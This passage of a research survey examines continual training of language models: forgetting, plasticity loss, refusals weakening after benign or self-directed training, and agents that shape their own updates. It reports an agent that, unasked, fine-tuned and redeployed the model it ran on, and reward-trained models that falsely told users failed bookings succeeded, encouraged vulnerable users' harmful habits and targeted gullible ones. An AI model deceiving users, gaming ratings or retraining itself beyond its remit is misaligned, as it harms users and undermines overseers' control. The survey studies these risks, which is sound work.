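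To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a small network already partly trained to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and to recognise items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The best predictor was KL(*π*₀ ‖ *π*), the divergence between the starting model and the new one on the new task's inputs. A quadratic fit to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, the same divergence explained 71%.

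This would be very useful if it held generally. Nobody can list everything a language model could do before an update, but a developer can measure the divergence on the new task without data from the old ones.

The even-or-odd task shows how two equally accurate models can diverge from their starting point by different amounts. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network starts by giving all ten digits a probability of 10%. It could learn to answer 0 for every even picture with a probability of 98.2%, leaving 0.2% for each other digit. Or it could raise all five even digits to 19.8% each and lower the odd ones to 0.2% each. Both networks would be right 99% of the time, but the first would diverge from the start by 3.3 and the second by 1.6.

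Reinforcement learning tends towards the closer solution because it works with answers the model already gives. Removing the wrong answers and keeping the right ones in their old proportions produces the always-correct distribution nearest to the original, measured by KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀). Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to the nearest correct policy, under assumptions that neural networks generally don't meet. Supervised training moves the model towards whatever the training examples contain, even if they label every even digit as 0.

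If closeness is what limits forgetting, supervised training on the right examples should also cause little of it. In the small network, the researchers could calculate which perfectly accurate distribution was closest and draw labels from it. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which only tends towards such a distribution. Nobody can do this calculation for a language model's free-form answers.

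Learning from mistakes does not seem to explain why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. On the chemistry questions, a version that ignored wrong answers preserved them about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

### A weaker correlation

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) reports a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The two methods differed most on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's Countdown score by 60.4 points and its average on other tests by half a point. Supervised fine-tuning raised the Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered the average on other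 tests by 36.4 points. In a test of ordinary conversation, the supervised model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero.

Divergence predicted forgetting less well here. Their correlation across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, which means a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. A curve might explain somewhat more, so the 27% isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 71%.

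Part of the scatter probably comes from comparing different tasks. Training a small Llama model on Countdown with GRPO produced a divergence of 70.6 and no loss on other tasks, while supervised training on instruction following produced a smaller divergence, 61.1, and a loss of 26.2 points. But a larger divergence can accompany less forgetting within one task too. On general-knowledge questions, training the small Llama on a larger model's answers produced more divergence than training it on its own answers (48.4 against 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6).

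A model can forget a lot when it is trained to copy its own correct answers, which is hard to explain under the theory because these answers should keep it close to where it started. Perhaps repeated training on a few saved answers per question teaches the model those particular answers instead of the whole range it used to give. Chen and colleagues found that collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. This suggests that the data used in live training can be somewhat out of date and still protect old abilities.

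Both groups agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting and that on-policy data is the main reason. Chen and colleagues also found that removing the KL penalty or GRPO's advantage calculation had little effect on forgetting in most cases. The groups disagree about how far a developer can rely on the divergence to gauge forgetting.

Later work hasn't settled whether divergence predicts forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each estimate used only six results. The theory in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports the broader contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning. In its simplified model, supervised training on new data alone eventually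 removes the old behaviour completely, while mixing in 10% old data preserves a 10% share of it. Reinforcement learning can keep the old behaviour without old data, but the proof assumes a training target that already includes that behaviour. A large divergence is therefore a reasonable warning sign when comparing versions trained on the same task, but a version with a small divergence still needs retesting.

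### Longer series of updates

A coding assistant that gets a new checkpoint every five hours would get more than 1,700 in a year. The experiments above mostly trained a model on one new task, so they can't show whether small losses add up.

Hu and colleagues trained large robot models on one manipulation task after another, using low-rank adapters and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 points on average, and retention stayed high in a sequence of 30 tasks. This result depended on the reinforcement learning, the adapters and the size of the model. In one set of tasks, the loss was 0.3 points with all three, 40.9 points without adapters and 78.7 points with supervised training in place of reinforcement learning. When a small network replaced the large model, its success rate fell from about 67% to 13%.

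The adapters may help by spreading changes more evenly across layers, since training all the weights changed some layers far more than others. Adapters with 512 numbers in the middle, instead of the usual 32, allow much more complex changes but still lost only 0.6 points.

Language-model agents have also retained earlier skills fairly well. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a simulated web shop and then on a crafting game, and its score in the shop went from 86.5 to 86.3. Over a sequence of five environments, forgetting became more noticeable in a household simulation and a search task. Training could also damage abilities the agent had never practised. After training only in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the valid actions at every step, an agent's score in the shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this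 drop to the agent becoming dependent on the list.

The results are worse when tasks have less in common. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images and text on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may retain a familiar task just because it saw similar material in pretraining. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO, and CPO is the remedy they propose.

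| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average on the same tasks at the end | Average on eleven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

The untrained model scored 59.5% on the eleven other tests, so all methods except CPO damaged its general abilities. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training, but a loss of 11 to 14 points on the trained tasks is substantial.

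Luo and colleagues think the usual KL penalty looks for drift in the wrong place. GRPO measures divergence on the new task, so a model can stay close to its old answers about charts while its answers about navigation change. They prove a limit based on the old task instead:

change in average reward ≤ *B* · √(*H* · *D*/2)

*B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D* is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, *D* must be at most 0.00002 to guarantee a loss of no more than 10 points. Real losses can be much smaller than the limit, so the limit is more useful for showing what to measure than for predicting the damage.

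Old data is often unavailable, for privacy or other reasons. CPO therefore penalizes further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the assumption that those tasks depend on them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped, which supports the assumption. But even with CPO, accuracy on one test of questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

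A single training run can also erase what the model learned earlier in that run. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) retested a coding agent on tasks it had stopped training on. Between training steps 350 and 500, the average reward on one collection of these tasks fell from 0.952 to 0.851, and it fell by similar amounts on two others. The reward displayed during training covered only the tasks still in use, so it couldn't show these drops.

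Some of that loss came from attempts that ended in an invalid format or ran out of space. These rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200, and each received a reward of −1. If they would otherwise have earned the average reward, they account for about 0.04 of the 0.10 decline. Retraining on old tasks might restore lost knowledge, but format errors may need a separate penalty or shorter tasks.

When a developer has old prompts, replaying them can work well. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer some earlier prompts and mixed its answers into later training. In their hardest test, the average performance loss on earlier tasks fell from 13.9 points to 2.3 with a replay budget of 1%, and to 0.7 with 10%. The method depends on good answers, since replaying the model's low-scoring ones did worse than replaying the original data.

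### Losing the ability to learn

A live agent needs to learn new skills as well as keep old ones. Researchers call a decline in the ability to learn loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training image networks on thousands of small tasks of equal difficulty, such as telling cats from houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse.

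The same problem occurred in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot trained with PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then deteriorated, even though its surroundings never changed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by keeping weights small and regularly resetting a tiny share of little-used units to random values. They judged a systematic test on large language models too expensive at the time.

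Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, have since tested language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, leaving out those that encode individual tokens. The models read eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals, the researchers trained a temporary copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. All the models at first learned Vietnamese faster or about as fast, and later more slowly. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began roughly followed

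*T* = 0.000013 · *P*⁰·⁸²⁷,

where *P* is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by about 77%. Extended to larger models, the formula predicts a start after 1.8 trillion tokens for 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for 7 billion.

Those predictions go far beyond the sizes tested, and the measured declines were small compared with the robot's collapse. The decline also appeared when the languages were mixed throughout, so ordinary pretraining may reduce plasticity somewhat before live training begins. Dormant units don't fully explain the decline. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer were dormant, but dormancy did not keep rising in the model with the most severe decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested next-token prediction, and it is unclear how much plasticity a large agent would lose through small reward-based updates.

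### Whether refusals fade like skills

Developers train chatbots and agents to refuse harmful requests, usually late in training. Since a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, several groups have found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken those refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that this is harder to prevent than damage from harmful examples, because a filter for toxic text has nothing to remove. In one explanation it describes, refusals hold while the model's weights stay within a region called the "safe basin", and training for another purpose can move them out of it.

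*RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models on school mathematics problems and found that this made them substantially less safe, although training on harmful examples reduced safety more. The models used low-rank adapters, which had helped protect robot skills when combined with reinforcement learning. Adapters evidently aren't enough to protect refusals during supervised training.

Losing a refusal may differ from losing a skill, because the model may still have the knowledge behind the refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that speech-processing models refused less after harmless fine-tuning but could still detect harmful content. A developer who only checks whether an updated model can recognise a harmful request could therefore miss the change.

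RefusalGuard proposes a remedy that tries to preserve the geometry of a model's internal representations. This method kept much more of the safety training after the model was trained on the mathematics problems, and it still gave competitive results on them. But in a harsher test with harmful training data, a protected Qwen model scored 63.5% on mathematics, compared with 72.5% with ordinary adapters.

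Reinforcement learning might preserve refusals better, but the evidence is indirect. *Retaining by Doing* measured forgetting with five tests, two of them for safety, and the average score barely fell in most GRPO runs. But a small fall in the average could include a large fall on one test. When GRPO trained the larger Llama model to follow instructions, the average fell by 3.4 points, which could reflect a 17-point fall on one safety test and no change on the other four.

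The rewards in those experiments also depended only on correct answers to harmless tasks. In live use, people may reject a refusal because they wanted the answer, and training on their reactions would then make refusals less likely. Keeping the model close to its starting version could slow that change, but the reward would still favor fewer refusals.

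## Experiments with models that direct their own fine-tuning

In most of the forgetting experiments, people chose the tasks, the reward and when to train. In other experiments, the model does part of this work. These range from models that only score their own answers to an agent that decided, without being asked, to retrain the model it ran on. People still made the remaining choices, and the results depend heavily on what they chose.

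### A reward from the model's own votes

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on questions for which nobody has supplied the answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replace the missing answers with a vote:

1. The model answers the same question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the label.
3. Every answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
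4. GRPO updates the weights, using 32 of the 64 answers.

The researchers trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then measured its accuracy on the same questions. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. AIME 2024 is an American mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

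| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, so it wasn't just memorizing the answers that won its votes. On MATH-500, it learned almost as well from votes as from the true answers.

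A model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than those votes were. On AMC, another mathematics competition, a small Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than that of its original majority vote. The model votes again at every step, so improvement on some questions can produce better labels for others.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may have learned to finish within the limit. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the model knowing too little to begin with.

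### When the majority is wrong

A shop raises a price of $100 by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The final price is $96, but a model might often answer $100. Suppose it answers ten times and gives $100 six times, $96 three times and $80 once. A majority vote makes $100 the label, so the six $100 answers each get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, which gives each $100 answer an advantage of +0.82. The correct answer gets −1.22, the same as $80. After the update, $100 is likely to win the next vote by a wider margin.

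*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes round after round. It proposes checking the answers with a tool, such as a calculator for the shop's price, before they count.

More votes help only if the model is usually right. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of being right and all the wrong answers agree. Three votes then produce the right label 65% of the time, and 64 votes about 93% of the time. If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, 64 votes produce the wrong label about 93% of the time.

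*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. It tracks two numbers that can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. The match rate is the share of answers that agree with the winner, which is 60% in the shop example. The flip rate is the share of recent steps in which the winner changed. These can reveal an unstable vote, but a match rate that climbs steadily to 100% could mean that the model has settled on either the right answer or a wrong one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a majority can reflect a systematic error, and that voting discards the other information in the answers, such as the fact that $96 came second in the shop example.

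Zuo and colleagues explain why TTRL can still work on hard questions. On AIME, the vote initially produced the right label only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. A wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still gets the correct reward of 0.

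A high share of correct rewards, such as that 92%, doesn't guarantee that training favours the correct answer. Suppose the ten answers about the shop had been $100 twice, the correct $96 once and seven different wrong amounts. Seven of the ten rewards would be correct, but $100 would get an advantage of +2 and $96 one of −0.5, so training on that question would favour a wrong answer. The improvement on AIME therefore probably came from questions where the vote was right, or became right as the model improved on other questions.

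Using TTRL for agents would be harder, because a program has to compare the answers. Two good repairs of the same function rarely match character for character, and an agent can't repeat an action like emailing a customer 64 times to find the most common version. The AIME runs also went through the questions 80 times, with 64 answers each time, for a total of 5,120 answers per question. That much computation may be practical for a fixed set of hard problems, but not for every request a programmer types.

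### Notes a model writes for its own training

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that lets a model write its own training data, called a self-edit. SEAL puts one training loop inside another. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reads a short passage and writes a list of its implications.

The inner loop scores a set of notes. The researchers fine-tune a low-rank adapter on the notes, then ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

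The outer loop teaches the model to write better notes. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five sets of notes, and the researchers run the inner loop three times on each set to reduce the effect of chance. They keep the best set for each passage and fine-tune the model to write notes like those. Then they repeat the process with another 50 passages.

This is a simple form of policy gradient. If *s* is a set of notes and *R* is 1 for the sets they keep and 0 for the others, the outer loop follows

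E[*R* · ∇log *π*(*s* | passage)].

The rejected notes get a reward of 0 and don't affect training, so the method amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the good notes. Zweiger and colleagues chose it after finding PPO and GRPO unstable. They also had to test the notes on the current version of the model, since notes that help one version may not help the next.

The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage.

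| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own notes, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model learned almost nothing from the passage alone, so nearly all of its improvement came from the notes. After two rounds, the model's own notes were slightly better for training it than notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, and clearly better with 200 passages.

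Changing the instruction could help as much as the outer loop. The untrained note-writer reached 49.3% when the researchers asked it for a long list of implications and 49.4% when they asked it to rewrite the passage in several ways. Two rounds of the outer loop raised these results by 2.5 and 6.2 points respectively. In an example the researchers give, the trained model's notes had also become much longer and more detailed, so the outer loop may partly have taught the model to write more.

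This method requires a lot of computation. Testing one set of notes means training and questioning a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Each round needs 750 such tests, or about six hours on two H100 processors.

Zweiger and colleagues also had the model learn eight passages one after another. Its scores on the earlier passages gradually declined, though they never collapsed. SEAL does nothing to prevent this forgetting, and its reward depends only on how well the model answers questions about the new passage.

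In Zweiger and colleagues' experiments, every passage came with questions and known answers, which a company's new documents would lack. They suggest that the model could write the questions itself while the text is still in its context. But a model that has misread the text might then put the same mistake into both the notes and the answer key and get a high reward for it, much as a common wrong answer does in TTRL.

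### Choosing how to train

SEAL can also let the model choose its own training settings. Zweiger and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The model chose how to vary the examples (for instance, by rotating or resizing the grids), the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and which tokens to train on. After the outer loop had trained it on 11 puzzles, 29 of its 40 sets of choices for eight new puzzles led to a correct solution (72.5%), compared with 20% before that training. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight, but the researchers had picked puzzles that could be solved with those settings.

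*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. But in SEAL and that follow-up, the model may produce only data and settings for an update method that people fixed in advance.

*SOLAR* (Vetcha and Liu, 2026) lets the model choose the method as well. A separate network first generates a starting adapter from 128 example questions without answers. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters then chooses how to improve the result. It can train further on the example questions, mix parts of the adapter, combine the predictions of several adapters, or adjust the model's internal activations. A choice that raises accuracy gets a reward of 1, and the model learns to make such choices, as in SEAL.

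On five common-sense tests, SOLAR averaged 59.5%, compared with 49.0% for an earlier method that generates an adapter in a similar way and stops there. On five tests in other fields, the averages were 34.1% and 25.7%. The model had much less freedom than "open-ended" in SOLAR's full title implies. Vetcha and Liu plan three levels: the model first picks one method from a list, then combines several in sequence, and finally invents its own. Their results come from the first level, using a list they compiled by hand. The small model had such trouble writing its choice in the required format that a larger model had to correct the output. Vetcha and Liu also describe a penalty against forgetting, but they report no test of how well the model still performs earlier tasks.

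*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, from later in 2026, describes a less constrained model that edits its own weights. The researchers also tested it on a damaged copy of itself, which had a definite fault to find. The ability appeared only in larger models, which suggests that experiments with models of SOLAR's size are weak evidence of what larger ones can do.

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside another network's training run. The agent reads the network's internal state, works out what it is failing to learn, and then changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture while training continues. The company tried this on nanochat, a small language model. *SIA-W* starts with cheaper changes. Its agent first improves its own tools and prompts, and only then updates its weights by reinforcement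 learning on feedback from the task. On LawBench, a test of legal classification, the combination scored 16 points higher than tools and prompts alone.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. The studies don't yet establish improvement that is unrestricted or reliably speeds up. SEAL is an example of limited improvement, since the model learned to write better notes but the gains became small after two rounds.

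### Refusals after self-training

A model that gets better at coding by training itself may also become less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* by comparing models before and after three kinds of self-training.

| Self-training method | Starting models | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero: one model invents coding problems and solves them | Qwen2.5 Base and Coder, with 7 and 14 billion parameters | Harmful requests from HarmBench, SALAD-Bench and HEx-PHI; for the Coder models, also requests for malicious code from RedCode-Gen |
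| AgentGen: a model invents environments and planning tasks, and an agent trains on them | Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters | Agent-SafetyBench |
| SEAgent: an agent that operates a computer sets itself new tasks based on its failures | UI-TARS with 7 billion parameters | RiOSWorld, which tests risky computer use |

Absolute Zero gives the model the most control over its data. It rewards the model both for inventing problems it can learn from and for solving them, and it checks the model's answers by running code.

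Every model trained on data it had generated became less safe. After self-training, 59.5% of the 7-billion-parameter Base model's responses were safe. Extra safety training raised this to 62.75%, which was still below the starting level. When the researchers repeated Absolute Zero for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps, safety declined gradually. SEAgent became less safe in most risk categories. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

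The self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful. This fits the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but it makes the cause harder to identify. Shao and colleagues compared each model with its earlier self, not with a copy trained for equally long on problems written by people, so the decline may have come mostly from reinforcement learning on code in general rather than from the model's choice of problems. The Qwen Base models also hadn't been through the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, so their decline is a poor guide to how much a released assistant would lose.

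### Agents that change without new weights

Shao and colleagues also ran experiments in which the weights stayed frozen. In one, a coding agent with 480 billion parameters worked through software tasks for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. With these strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests to write malicious code, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not as rules, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. An agent can evidently become much less likely to refuse harmful requests without any training, though deleting the saved strategies would undo this.

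Memory can also teach an agent to repeat highly rated actions when it shouldn't. The researchers wrote 40 cases, each with a made-up history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often copied the actions that had earned good ratings, even when this was against the interests of the user or the company. No model did this without the memory. The researchers chose histories that would encourage this behavior, so the results don't show how often real ratings would cause it.

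In another experiment, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety had collapsed because it had learned to connect refunds with good ratings. Occasional tests might have caught the self-trained models' gradual decline early, but testing this agent at round 50 would have revealed no problem.

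One of the tool experiments used 25 pairs of tasks in which an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the attempts were unsafe, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent used it carelessly. In another experiment, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects. The best of six models refused to turn these projects into tools only 7.28% of the time, and a prompt to check for safety raised this to 69.0%. These are failures of code review, and they don't depend on whether the agent's weights have changed.

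### An agent that chose to retrain its own model

In each of the training experiments so far, people had decided that the model should train. Irregular left that open.

| Experiment | Reward or goal | Training data | Method and settings | Decision to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | The model, by voting | People chose the questions | People | People |
| SEAL with passages | People, through questions and answers | The model, from passages people chose | People | People |
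| SEAL with puzzles | People, through known solutions | The model, by varying given examples | The model, within a fixed method | People |
| SOLAR | People, through test accuracy | People supplied the examples | The model, from a list | People |
| Absolute Zero | People, through a program that runs the code | The model | People | People |
| Irregular | People asked for correct outputs | The agent | The agent, with tools people supplied | The agent |

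Irregular used one copy of an open-weights model to power a coding agent and another copy to power an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain requests, such as adding a column to a table, into commands in kelp, a query language Irregular had made up for the experiment. At first, the application got none of the test queries right.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training software, the model's weights and the deployment pipeline. It traced the problem to the model that it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model, and replaced the old version. This changed the application and every future copy of the agent, although the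 copy doing the work kept running on the old weights.

Capable models repeatedly proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the update. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application. They seem to have been picking the most promising repair, and the pattern can be explained without assuming that they wanted to change themselves. Fine-tuning was also a reasonable choice, since a model that has never seen a language can learn it from examples. A guide to kelp in the application's instructions might also have worked, since notes worked well in other experiments when an agent lacked facts.

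The updates also had side effects unrelated to kelp. Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a learned refusal. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model, including those unrelated to the repair. A programmer who tested only the kelp queries would not have noticed either change.

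Irregular supplied the weights, the training tools and the deployment path, so its experiments can't show how often deployed agents have all three. A coding assistant that uses a company's closed model over the internet can't retrain it this way, because it doesn't have the weights. The set-up is more realistic for organizations that run an open model on their own machines and use it for several jobs. Suppose 2% of coding agents had the necessary access, half of those proposed retraining when they met a suitable fault, and half of the proposals led to a new model in service. Then 0.5% of coding agents would replace their own model when they met such a fault. Experiments like Irregular's can help estimate how often agents with access propose retraining and how often those proposals lead to a new model in service, but only a survey of real systems could establish how many agents have the access.

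Real systems also differ in ways that could push the number up or down. Many companies have a person review changes before they go live, and a reviewer might well stop a new model that nobody had asked for. But a maintenance agent may work for months and handle hundreds of faults, so it would eventually make even a rare choice. Repeated repairs could also do damage that doesn't show after one, since SEAL's model was already losing what it had learned from earlier passages within eight updates.

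## Experiments on unwanted behaviour learned from reward

The agents in Irregular's experiments caused side effects while fixing a fault that people had asked them to fix. A reward can cause unwanted behaviour more directly, by reinforcing something nobody wanted. Suppose a coding assistant gets a point for every edit the programmer keeps, and once gets it by hiding a failed test. It may learn only to hide failed tests, it may start hiding failures in other kinds of work too, or it may hide them only from programmers who never check. Researchers have produced all three outcomes since 2024, though mostly with small models, simulated users or knowledge they planted themselves.

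### Simulated users who approve of harm

Carroll and colleagues' theory of influenceable rewards predicts that an agent can gain by changing its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a related danger: some users already reward answers that harm them. They trained Llama 3 8B, a model that had been through safety training, in a loop that resembles live-feedback training:

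1. The model talks with simulated users, whose opening situations never repeat.
2. A second language model plays each user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes the first group of replies more likely and the second less likely, and the new version meets new users.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a therapy setting, users wanted approval for habits such as gambling or stealing, and the model learned to give it. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, considered selling medicine from work. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep the stock looking right.

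In a booking setting, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices and to agree with extreme political views.

### How the model picked its targets

Because most people don't want a therapist to encourage their addiction, Williams and colleagues ran a further experiment in which only some therapy users rewarded harmful answers and the rest preferred sound advice. The model could read notes on each user, and the notes described the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

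A short calculation shows why a reward can favour this. Suppose a harmful answer gains a point with a user who likes such answers and loses a point with anyone else. It then pays only if more than half of the users who receive it like it. Suppose also that a certain phrase appears in the notes of 90% of the 2% and of 1% of the others. Among users with the phrase, the share who like harmful answers is

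(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 65%.

Among users without the phrase, it is about 0.2%, so the highest reward comes from giving harmful answers to users with the phrase and good advice to the rest.

The cue can be anything that correlates with the ratings. In one version, the only difference was that users who rewarded harm liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster from the colours than from the notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm, and mistakenly did so in 20% of conversations with users whose feedback was sound.

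### Remedies that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the therapy model remained almost as harmful, but it did better on public safety tests, which made the problem harder to find.

Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but the booking model switched from claiming that bookings had succeeded to steering users away from booking. The filter often missed this, even though they had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deception. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

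The booking experiment may exaggerate how readily a filter leads a model to talk users out of a booking. In the example Williams and colleagues give, the error message also told the model not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which might have made this tactic easier to learn.

### Would real users teach the same thing?

One objection to these experiments is that the people in them were simulated. Williams and colleagues accept that some of their settings are unrealistic, including the tool that always fails, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They add that a small minority of users who give poor feedback is enough to produce it. Testing their models on real people would also have been expensive and ethically difficult.

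Later evidence from real users supports part of this reply. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated, looking for ones in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but fell well below it when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Users evidently give lower ratings when they notice harm, but training on those ratings would still reinforce harmful behaviour that they miss.

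These ratings don't show how training on them would change a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. Its choices didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. A developer that combines user ratings with other judgements may therefore avoid some of the damage.

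The vulnerable minority may also be smaller than 2%. In a random sample of Claude conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. If one user in 300 rewarded harmful answers, only 23% of those with the telltale phrase in the calculation above would do so, and the model would need a more reliable cue for targeting to increase its reward. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect weakening as they reduced the share of vulnerable users to 2%, but they didn't test smaller shares.

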